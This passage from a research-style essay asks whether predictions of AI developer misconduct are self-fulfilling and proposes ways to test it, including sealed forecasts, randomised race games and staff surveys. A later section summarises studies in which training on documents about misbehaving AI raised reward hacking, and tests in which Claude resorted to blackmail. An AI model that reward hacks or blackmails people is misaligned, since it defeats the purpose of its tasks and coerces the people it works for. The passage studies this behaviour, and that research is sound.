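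| What the critic does | Chance of misconduct if legislators are 40% likely to respond to the full forecast | Chance of misconduct if they are 20% likely to respond to it |
|---|---|---|
| Publishes the full forecast | 44% | 52% |
| Publishes a softer version | 48% | 51.5% |
| Keeps quiet | 50% | 50% |

With these numbers, the softer version is never the best choice, because it loses too much of the legislators' attention relative to how much it calms the rivals. Different numbers might lead to a different conclusion, but softening a warning is not always a safe compromise.

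If people who expect misconduct say nothing, legislators hear mainly from the companies, and a developer that breaks a promise can say that nobody saw it coming. Warning regulators in private would avoid alarming rivals, but a regulator who faces no public pressure can ignore the warning, and the public has no way of knowing that she received it. People who find flaws in software often tell the company first and publish after a fixed period, commonly 90 days. A critic could likewise wait before publishing a prediction, to give the developer time to show that it will run a disputed test.

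The claim that predicting misconduct makes it more likely is also convenient for anyone who wants critics to be quiet. A developer can make this claim about any prediction, and nobody can disprove it in a single case. If the developer then misbehaves, it can blame the people who warned about it. OpenAI's exit agreements show that developers sometimes want silence for reasons unrelated to preventing a race. This doesn't make the claim false, and Huang's employment at Anthropic doesn't refute her argument. Critics also have an interest in believing that their warnings help. But somebody who asks a critic to keep quiet should at least be able to say who would behave worse after reading the prediction, and why.

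### Flat predictions and conditional warnings

A softer warning may lose the legislators' attention because it gives them less reason to act. A conditional warning may keep their attention by naming a step they could take, and may also make the outcome seem less inevitable.

Suppose a critic thinks a developer is 80% likely to skip its promised tests if outside auditors don't get access and 20% likely if they do. She thinks there is an even chance that they will, so her overall prediction is 50%. A legislator would need to see the two conditional predictions, not just the 50%, to learn that she thinks access would reduce the risk by 60 percentage points.

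Rivals may react less well to a conditional warning. A rival that expects the auditors to get access may be reassured by the 20% forecast, but one that is sure they won't will read the warning as a forecast of 80%, which is more alarming than the flat 50%. So a critic who wants to avoid starting a race should make the warning depend on a step that people think might happen.

Nobody seems to have tested how the wording of a prediction affects an AI developer. The closest large body of evidence concerns frightening messages to individuals, mostly about their own health. In a 2015 meta-analysis of 127 articles, Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues found that such messages had a modest positive effect (about 0.29 standard deviations) on attitudes, intentions and behaviour. The effect was larger when the message also assured people that they could do something about the danger. Tannenbaum's team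 found no circumstances in which the messages backfired.

These findings probably apply better to the legislators and employees who hear a warning than to the developer it concerns. A smoker who reads about lung cancer can protect himself by quitting, whereas a developer may profit from the misconduct it is warned about. Telling the developer that it could behave better gives it no new reason to do so.

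*AI 2027* moved some way towards conditional warnings. Its two endings start from roughly the same premises, so readers can see that a decision to slow down might change the outcome. Kokotajlo told jasmi.news that his team was working on another branch to show what would happen if people followed its policy recommendations. The Illinois bill's supporters had a simpler task, because they could name a step within the legislature's power. A warning that developers will cut corners unless every major country agrees to stop them might be just as accurate, but it would not have given state senators a measure to vote for.

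## How to test whether such predictions change developers' conduct

Nobody seems to have measured how a published prediction of misconduct changes what an AI developer does. Informed critics predict misconduct where it is already likely, so comparing the promises they expected developers to break with the promises nobody doubted would not isolate the effect of the predictions.

Suppose developers make 50 shaky promises and 50 solid ones, and break 60% of the shaky ones and 20% of the solid ones regardless of what anyone predicts. Critics with some inside knowledge predict a breach for 40 of the shaky promises and 10 of the solid ones. Developers then break 52% of the promises that critics doubted and 28% of the rest. The predictions seem to have nearly doubled the rate of misconduct, although they had no effect. If each prediction had instead cut the chance of a breach by 10 percentage points,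 the figures would be 42% and 28%, and the predictions would still seem to increase misconduct even though they reduced it.

A single event can also affect both predictions and conduct. If a developer's head of safety resigns, critics will predict skipped tests, and the company may skip tests because it has nobody to run them. People easily overlook such common causes when they look back at a famous forecast. A LessWrong post, *examples of self fulfilling prophecies in ai alignment*, claims that the 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* probably helped cause Stargate, a huge data-centre project. The essay had predicted enormous spending on data centres, but that spending was already growing fast, and the post doesn't consider what would have happened without the essay.

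A third obstacle is that there are very few developers. Suppose a researcher picks three of six companies at random and publishes predictions of misconduct about only those three. All three then misbehave, and none of the others does. There are 20 ways to choose three companies out of six, so if the predictions had no effect and three companies were going to misbehave anyway, the researcher had a 1 in 20 chance of naming exactly those three. The chance of naming exactly the other three was the same. A two-sided exact test counts both possibilities, giving a *p*-value of 2/20, or 0.10, which misses the usual standard of 0.05 even though the two groups differed as much as they could.

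If eight companies were split into two groups of four, a perfect difference between the groups would give a *p*-value of about 0.03. If one company in each group went against the pattern, the *p*-value would rise to 0.49. The companies also read about each other, so a prediction about one may change how the others behave, leaving no unaffected group for comparison.

### Before and after publication

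An event study measures how conduct changed from shortly before a publication to shortly after it, then compares that change with the changes around many other dates. For *AI 2027*, a researcher could count the safety reports that developers failed to publish on time in the three months on either side of April 2025. If the count changed more than it did around 95% of the other dates, coincidence would be an unlikely explanation, but other events that spring could still explain the change. Google, for instance, had released Gemini 2.5 Pro without its usual report shortly before *AI 2027* appeared.

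Developers plan releases months ahead, so a prediction may influence a decision whose results appear only much later. A prediction can also change how much misconduct people find. If a developer breaks 20 promises a year and outsiders detect half of the breaches, they count 10. If a prediction reduces the breaches to 16 but attracts reporters who detect three-quarters of them, the count rises to 12 even though misconduct has fallen.

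Event studies are more convincing when a forecast changes by mistake. *Projecting Confidence* (Westwood, Messing and Lelkes, 2020) describes such a mistake on the night of the 2018 American elections. At about 8.15 pm, the live forecast on the website FiveThirtyEight briefly gave the Republicans a 60% chance of winning the House of Representatives, because partial counts had biased its model's estimates. The Republicans' odds on the betting market PredictIt rose above 50%, and yields on American government bonds briefly rose by 0.02 to 0.04 percentage points.

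The mistake seems to have moved both markets, although some traders may have misread the same partial counts on their own. A similar accident in AI might happen if a forecasting site published the wrong probability and corrected it a week later. Investors could react within that week, but a developer would hardly have time to cancel a safety test. A study of such an error would therefore measure expectations much better than conduct.

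### Sealed forecasts

A researcher could create the missing comparison by publishing some forecasts and hiding others. She would estimate the chance that a developer will break each of many specific promises, such as to release a report by a certain date. For each promise, she would toss a coin to decide whether to publish the forecast or seal it until the deadline has passed. She could post a digital fingerprint of each sealed file when she seals it, to prove later that she didn't change it.

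Because a coin decides whether each forecast is published or sealed, the promises in the two groups are equally shaky on average, and the difference in how often developers break them estimates the effect of publication. Suppose the forecaster puts the chance of a breach at 40% for every promise, and developers break 40% of those with published forecasts and 30% of those with sealed ones. Her published forecasts look perfectly accurate, partly because publishing them raised the breach rate by 10 percentage points.

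To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the share of promises broken from 20% to 30%, such a study would need about 290 promises in each group. If six developers each made ten suitable promises per year, collecting enough would take almost ten years. It would probably take longer, because promises made by the same company are not independent of each other.

Other critics would keep publishing forecasts about the sealed promises, which would make the two groups more alike and the measured effect smaller. The forecaster would also have to exclude promises whose breach could hurt people, because she shouldn't hide a serious warning to improve an experiment. The study would then cover mostly minor promises, and developers may care less about predictions on those.

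### Why a good track record isn't enough

In 2020 Juan Perdomo, Tijana Zrnic, Celestine Mendler-Dünner and Moritz Hardt developed a general theory of performative prediction, their term for predictions that change what they predict. The theory helps show what a researcher could learn by varying published forecasts.

The theory starts from a distribution map, *D*(*θ*), which gives the distribution of outcomes that follows when someone publishes or uses a predictive model with parameters *θ*. For a single forecast of misconduct, *θ* is the published chance *p*, and *D*(*p*) has two possible outcomes, misconduct or no misconduct. The response curve gives the probability of misconduct at each *p*.

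The map's sensitivity, *ε*, limits how much a change in the model can change the outcomes. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) gives the definition for any two sets of parameters *θ* and *θ*′:

*W*₁(*D*(*θ*), *D*(*θ*′)) ≤ *ε* ‖*θ* − *θ*′‖

*W*₁ is the Wasserstein distance, roughly the amount of probability that must be moved to turn one distribution into the other, multiplied by how far it must move. For two weighted coins, it is the difference between their chances of heads. If misconduct follows 30% of the time after a forecast of 20%, and 50% of the time after a forecast of 60%, the distance is 0.2 and the forecasts differ by 0.4, so *ε* is at least 0.2/0.4 = 0.5. When the response curve is a straight line with slope *b*, *ε* is the absolute value of *b*. An industry in which predictions encourage misconduct can therefore be as sensitive as one in which they prevent it,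 so a test has to record the direction of the effect as well as its strength.

A model is at a stable point if it has the smallest possible expected error on the outcomes it produces. *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (2020) describes this as an equilibrium, since the forecaster has no reason to change a prediction that is already the best for the outcomes it has produced. Perdomo and his co-authors showed that a forecaster who keeps refitting her model to the latest outcomes will reach a stable point if *εβ*/*γ* is less than 1. Here *γ* is the minimum curvature of her error function, and *β* limits how fast its slope can change. With squared error and a single forecast, *β* and *γ* both equal 2, so the condition becomes *ε* < 1.

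*The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) points out that a stable forecast doesn't always have the lowest possible error. Suppose that announcing a forecast *p* makes the chance of misconduct 0.2 + 0.5*p*. The stable forecast is then 40%, and its average squared error is 0.24. If the forecaster announces 0% instead, misconduct happens 20% of the time and her average squared error falls to 0.20, so she gets a better score by publishing a number she knows is wrong. Anyone running a sealed-forecast study should therefore pay forecasters only for the accuracy of their sealed forecasts, which they can't improve by influencing developers.

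The standard theory assumes that a forecast has the same effect no matter when it is published, a property Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call statelessness. This assumption is probably false for AI developers, who may worry about the first prediction of a scandal but ignore the tenth. This limits what a researcher can learn by assigning new predictions to the same six companies every few months, because the effects of one round may continue into the next.

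### Reading a developer's files

Researchers don't need to study many developers if they can trace a decision through internal documents. Suppose a company shortens its safety tests a month after a critic predicts that its rival will do so. If a draft schedule from before the prediction already contains the shorter tests, the prediction can't have caused the change. If the schedule changed the day after the prediction, and a manager cited the critic's article as the reason in a message, the case for influence is much stronger.

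Even a message citing the prediction doesn't prove that it affected a decision, because managers may cite an article to justify what they already wanted to do. Suppose a researcher initially thinks there is a 20% chance that the prediction affected the decision. She expects to find a message citing it 40% of the time if it did, and 10% of the time if it didn't. Finding one would raise her estimate to 50%, while finding none would lower it only to about 14%, since people often don't write down their real reasons.

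Testimony can fill some gaps, but witnesses have reputations to protect and may not remember what first worried them. Court documents mainly cover companies that someone has sued, and lawyers select the ones that help their side. Before opening the files, a researcher should therefore choose which decision to study and list the evidence that would count against the predictions having influenced it. The result would explain what caused one decision, which might not be typical of the industry.

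### What election researchers randomised

Westwood and colleagues also ran two experiments to test whether forecasts of a candidate's chance of winning discourage people from voting. The experiments show how to assign forecasts at random.

In the first experiment, 4,151 members of a Pew Research Center survey panel read about an invented US Senate race. Some saw a candidate's expected share of the vote, some saw her chance of winning, and some saw both. The two numbers came from the same imaginary polls, but people shown a 55% vote share expected her to get 56.5% of the vote, while people shown the equivalent 87% chance of winning expected her to get 64.6%.

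People didn't fully believe the probability either. Those who read that she had an 87% chance of winning estimated her chances at only about 70% on average. A study of developers should therefore measure both the forecast probability and what readers expect after seeing it.

The second experiment was a game with real stakes, played by 1,171 people over five rounds. Players started with $15 and joined one of two teams. Voting for the team cost $1 and made it more likely to win. Each member gained $2 if the team won and lost $2 if it didn't. Before choosing whether to vote, players saw a vote share and a chance of winning that supposedly came from a poll of the players but were actually random.

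Players voted less often when the forecast chance of winning was further from even odds. A 70% chance of winning, compared with even odds, reduced voting by 3.4 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.8 to 5.1). Westwood and colleagues detected no effect of the forecast vote share. But the estimated reduction per point was similar for the vote share (0.13 percentage points) and the chance of winning (0.17), and the vote shares varied over a much narrower range, so the game was unlikely to reveal their effect.

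Players voted less whether the forecast favoured their own team or the other one. Forecasts would therefore make the predicted result less likely only if they reduced voting more among the leader's supporters than among the other side's, as Westwood and colleagues suspect happened in the 2016 presidential election. A study of developers should likewise measure how each audience responds before drawing a conclusion about the outcome.

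### Asking developers' staff

A survey could randomise what a developer's employees read about a rival. Half might read a real forecast that the rival is 70% likely to skip a promised test, and the other half an article of the same length about the rival's products. Everyone would then say how likely they think the rival is to skip the test, and how many weeks their own company should spend testing its next model.

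*Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) provides a precedent in its survey of AI researchers and the public. Respondents imagined that they worked at a technology company ten years in the future and had come to believe that its largest AI model had subjective experience. Some read nothing more, some also read that the company had safeguards and norms to make the model less likely to suffer, and the rest read that it had none.

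Among the 525 researchers in this experiment, average support for the project, on a scale from −2 to 2, was 0.52 with no further information. It was almost the same (0.54) when they were told there were safeguards, perhaps because they had assumed the company was careful, but −0.60 when they were told there were none. If staff also assume that rivals are fairly careful, a prediction of misconduct may affect them more than a reassurance would. But these researchers were reacting to stated facts about an imaginary employer, not to a forecast about a competitor.

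The main weakness of a staff survey is that employees' answers have no consequences for them. An employee may recommend eight weeks of testing in the survey but approve two weeks when a release is late. The researcher could add a choice with consequences, such as whether to volunteer for an extra hour of testing that week. A developer might also refuse to take part, and those that agreed would probably be the ones most confident about what their staff would say.

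### A safety race with forecasts

Games let researchers observe choices that affect players' earnings. The July 2026 race experiment by Fernández Domingos and Han varied the risk of a setback but let players form their own expectations about their rival. A new version could show some pairs a forecast before the first round and show the other pairs none. The forecast could be "this forecaster expects 70% of players to choose Unsafe".

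The number of players needed depends on the size of the effect. If *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the shares that choose Unsafe without and with the forecast, the number per group is approximately:

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

The 1.96 comes from the usual 5% significance level, and the 0.84 from an 80% chance of detecting a real effect (80% power). For a rise from 50% to 60%, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.49 / 0.01, or 384. A slightly more careful calculation gives 388, so the study needs about 390 independent players in each group.

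Partners respond to each other's choices, so they provide less information than two players from different pairs. The required number of players grows by a factor of 1 + *ρ*, where *ρ* is the correlation between partners' choices. If *ρ* is 0.3, each group needs about 510 players. First-round choices avoid this problem if the researcher assigns forecasts to players individually, because neither partner has yet seen what the other does. First choices may also have lasting effects. Players in the 2026 experiment who started with Unsafe were more likely to choose it later, though the link was only marginally significant in the fullest analysis.

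A forecast may raise Unsafe choices by less than 10 points. If the rise were 3.4 points, the size of the effect in the voting game, each group would need about 3,400 players making one choice each. Fernández Domingos and Han analysed 338 players in total. Westwood and colleagues needed fewer than 3,400 because each player made five choices and saw a wide range of forecasts.

Because the forecasts are assigned at random, the researcher can also estimate the slope of the response curve. If a forecast raises players' expectation of Unsafe play by 20 percentage points and the share of Unsafe choices by 5 percentage points, the slope is about 0.25, assuming the forecast affects choices only through expectations. The researcher can separately test the effect of publishing a forecast by telling some players that their rival has read the same one.

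A game between two rivals leaves out the people who might prevent misconduct. The researcher could add a third player who earns money when both companies are safe, reads the forecast, and can pay to inspect one of them. Forecasts might increase Unsafe choices in races without an inspector and reduce them in races with one. Even with this change, the results would be weak evidence of how chief executives decide.

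### Role-play and AI agents

In a role-play exercise, experienced people act as chief executives, regulators and journalists for a day. They can negotiate, leak documents or invent a response the designers didn't think of, so the exercise may reveal ways a forecast affects conduct that a game with only two choices can't. A researcher could run the same scenario several times and, in half of the sessions, publish a fictional forecast of misconduct.

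Each session counts as one observation, however many people attend, because everyone in the room affects everyone else. With six sessions split three and three, as with six companies, the *p*-value can't be lower than 0.10. A forceful participant can also decide the outcome of a session, and people may behave more recklessly when the AI isn't real. Exercises are therefore better for finding possible effects than for measuring them.

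AI agents can play thousands of races cheaply. In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had seven language models play companies in the race designed by Fernández Domingos and Han, who also took part in the new study. Before interpreting the models' choices, the researchers tested whether the models understood the game. Some recalled the rules well but were poor at tracking the state of the race or calculating expected payoffs. Their later choices changed when the researchers supplied the correct arithmetic or presented the possible responses differently, although the rules stayed the same.

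In a study of forecasts, a model may react to the wording of a forecast rather than its meaning. In the races run by Pham and colleagues, models that chose Unsafe about equally often still differed in how they responded to opponents and to being ahead or behind. Pham and colleagues do not treat the models as substitutes for people. They use the whole race as the unit of analysis and count a race as contaminated if any answer doesn't follow the required format, because one wrong move affects every later round.

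A hundred nine-round races between two AI agents produce 1,800 choices but only 100 independent races. Even those may amount to very few subjects, because running one model many times is more like asking one person repeatedly than recruiting many people. AI agents can help a researcher find unclear instructions before she pays human players, but they can't show how developers react to forecasts. A model that plays a reckless company may just be repeating descriptions of AI companies from its training data.

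### Experiments that change what a language model reads

Researchers have tested whether training a language model on text about misbehaving AI makes it misbehave. If it does, warnings about dangerous AI could be self-fulfilling in a different sense, because developers train new models on text from the internet. These experiments concern misbehaviour by AI systems, not misconduct by the companies that build them. But researchers can create several versions of the same model that differ only in their training text, which they cannot do with companies.

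In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking* (2025), Hu, Wright and colleagues trained models at Anthropic on two sets of invented documents, one with claims that Claude often engages in reward hacking and the other with claims that it never does. Reward hacking means getting a high score by defeating the purpose of a task. Neither set contained examples of the behaviour.

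In the largest model, the first set raised reward hacking from 4.7% to 9.1% of responses, and the second lowered it to 3.5%. The first set didn't make one of the other models worse, and the researchers don't know why. When they then gave a model more realistic training in how to behave, the most harmful effects almost disappeared, though slight increases in reward hacking remained. The team described the work as preliminary.

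In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) went further by training models almost from scratch. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, and was trained on about 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words). In two versions, invented documents about AIs that behaved well or badly made up about 1% of the training text. For another version, the researchers removed most text about AI. They then gave the models thousands of dilemmas, each with a good and a bad option. They had based the invented documents on some of these dilemmas, while the others came from a textbook and had no matching documents.

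| What the model read about AI | Bad choices on dilemmas with matching documents | Bad choices on textbook dilemmas |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Web text with most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Web text plus documents about misbehaving AI | 51% | 40% |
| Web text plus documents about well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

Extra stories about bad AI had a small effect on the matching dilemmas but not on the textbook ones, while stories about good AI had a large effect on both. The researchers trained each version only once because of the cost, so the difference between 45% and 51% could partly be chance variation between training runs. They had also written thousands of documents for each matching dilemma, far more than any critic could produce.

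The models then went through further training in how to follow instructions and avoid harm. With a prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the model first trained on text about good AI still did better than the one trained on ordinary text, choosing badly 9% of the time compared with 34%. But the model first trained on extra stories about bad AI now did better than the ordinary one too. Tice and colleagues suggest that bad behaviour may be easier to train out of a model that has been exposed to more of it.

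In March 2026, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reported a test of the same documents on a larger model, similar in size to the company's o4-mini. OpenAI trained one version on roughly 340 million tokens of text about well-behaved AI, another on the same amount about misbehaving AI, and a third on neither. It then trained all three to reason through mathematics and coding problems, without any safety training.

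The documents had the expected effects on the models' responses to dilemmas like those of Tice and colleagues, though the differences were smaller. In more realistic conversations, the models trained on either set of documents behaved at least as well as the one trained on neither. When the models carried out tasks as agents, the three versions did not differ significantly on average. OpenAI suggests that the documents may have worked by making the subject of good behaviour more prominent, whether the AI in the story behaved well or badly.

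Two months later, Anthropic reported better results from positive text. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) concluded that Claude had resorted to blackmail in the company's 2025 tests because its safety training had covered conversations but not tool use. They think that when Claude used tools, it fell back on what it had earlier learned to expect of AI, probably from science fiction. In another of these tests, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario was not named Claude.

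Training on stories about admirable AIs and documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's statement of how the model should behave) reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The stories were not about blackmail, and the improvement from such documents survived further training. This contradicts OpenAI's result less than it may seem to, because the documents were different and Kutasov and colleagues were trying to teach a particular character rather than a general belief about AI. They also got large improvements from a small set of conversations in which Claude advised users on ethical dilemmas, so stories are only one way to get this effect.

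AI Futures Project responded to this worry about its own scenario, *AI 2027*, before the 2026 results appeared. Its *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy* argues that later training shapes a model's conduct much more than the text it is first trained on, and that one more story is "a drop in the ocean". It adds that developers could remove such stories from the training data if the effect turned out to be serious. AI Futures Project has an interest in this conclusion, but the small effects of negative text in the later experiments mostly support it. The 2026 results give less support to the claim that early training matters little, since positive text had a large effect in two of the three studies.

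The post also included the joke that if models imitate the AIs they read about, a million stories about good AI would solve the problem. Scott Alexander, who co-wrote the post, later awarded $5,000 to Aaron Silverbook to produce about five thousand such novels with AI. Silverbook's team then supplied hundreds of thousands of stories for some of the experiments by Tice and colleagues.

None of these percentages applies to AI developers. A language model learns by predicting text, so it can come to behave the way that text describes AIs behaving. A company's managers, by contrast, read a prediction and then consider their rivals, customers and lawyers. Later training could weaken the documents' effect on a model, and a company's incentives might outweigh something its managers read, but the two are only loosely comparable.

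The methods carry over better. OpenAI's surprising result in conversations suggests that a comparison group should also read about safety, but without any prediction of misconduct. Otherwise a researcher could mistake the effect of thinking about safety for the effect of expecting others to neglect it. The textbook dilemmas suggest measuring choices that the prediction doesn't mention, and the later training suggests measuring again after people have faced their usual pressures for a while.

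### A study that could be done now

The most practical first study is the safety race with a randomised forecast. It needs no cooperation from developers, and researchers could recruit players on Prolific, as Fernández Domingos and Han did. The study should use their version with a maximum setback risk of 60%, because the better choice there can depend on what a player expects the rival to do.

Before the race, several forecasters who have seen earlier results would predict how many players will choose Unsafe. Half of the new players, chosen at random, would read one of the gloomiest of these forecasts and learn who made it. The other half would read a passage of the same length about the trade-off between speed and safety, with no prediction. The researchers would compare the share of each group that chooses Unsafe in the first round. After making that choice, players would state how likely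 they had thought their rival was to choose Unsafe, so that the researchers could check whether the forecast changed expectations.

The researchers would have to decide in advance the smallest effect that would matter. If they chose 5 percentage points, and half of the players chose Unsafe whatever they read, about 1,570 players per group would give an 80% chance of ruling out an increase that large. At £4 per player, all 3,140 would cost about £12,600. The researchers could also invite AI developers' staff to play as a separate group, although there would probably be too few of them for a precise estimate.

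The study would count against self-fulfilment among rivals if the gloomy forecast clearly made players expect more Unsafe choices but the 95% confidence interval for the change in their own Unsafe choices stayed below an increase of 5 points. If the whole interval was below zero, the forecast would have made players more careful. If the forecast didn't change expectations, the study would not have tested the theory, and the researchers would need a forecast that players believed.
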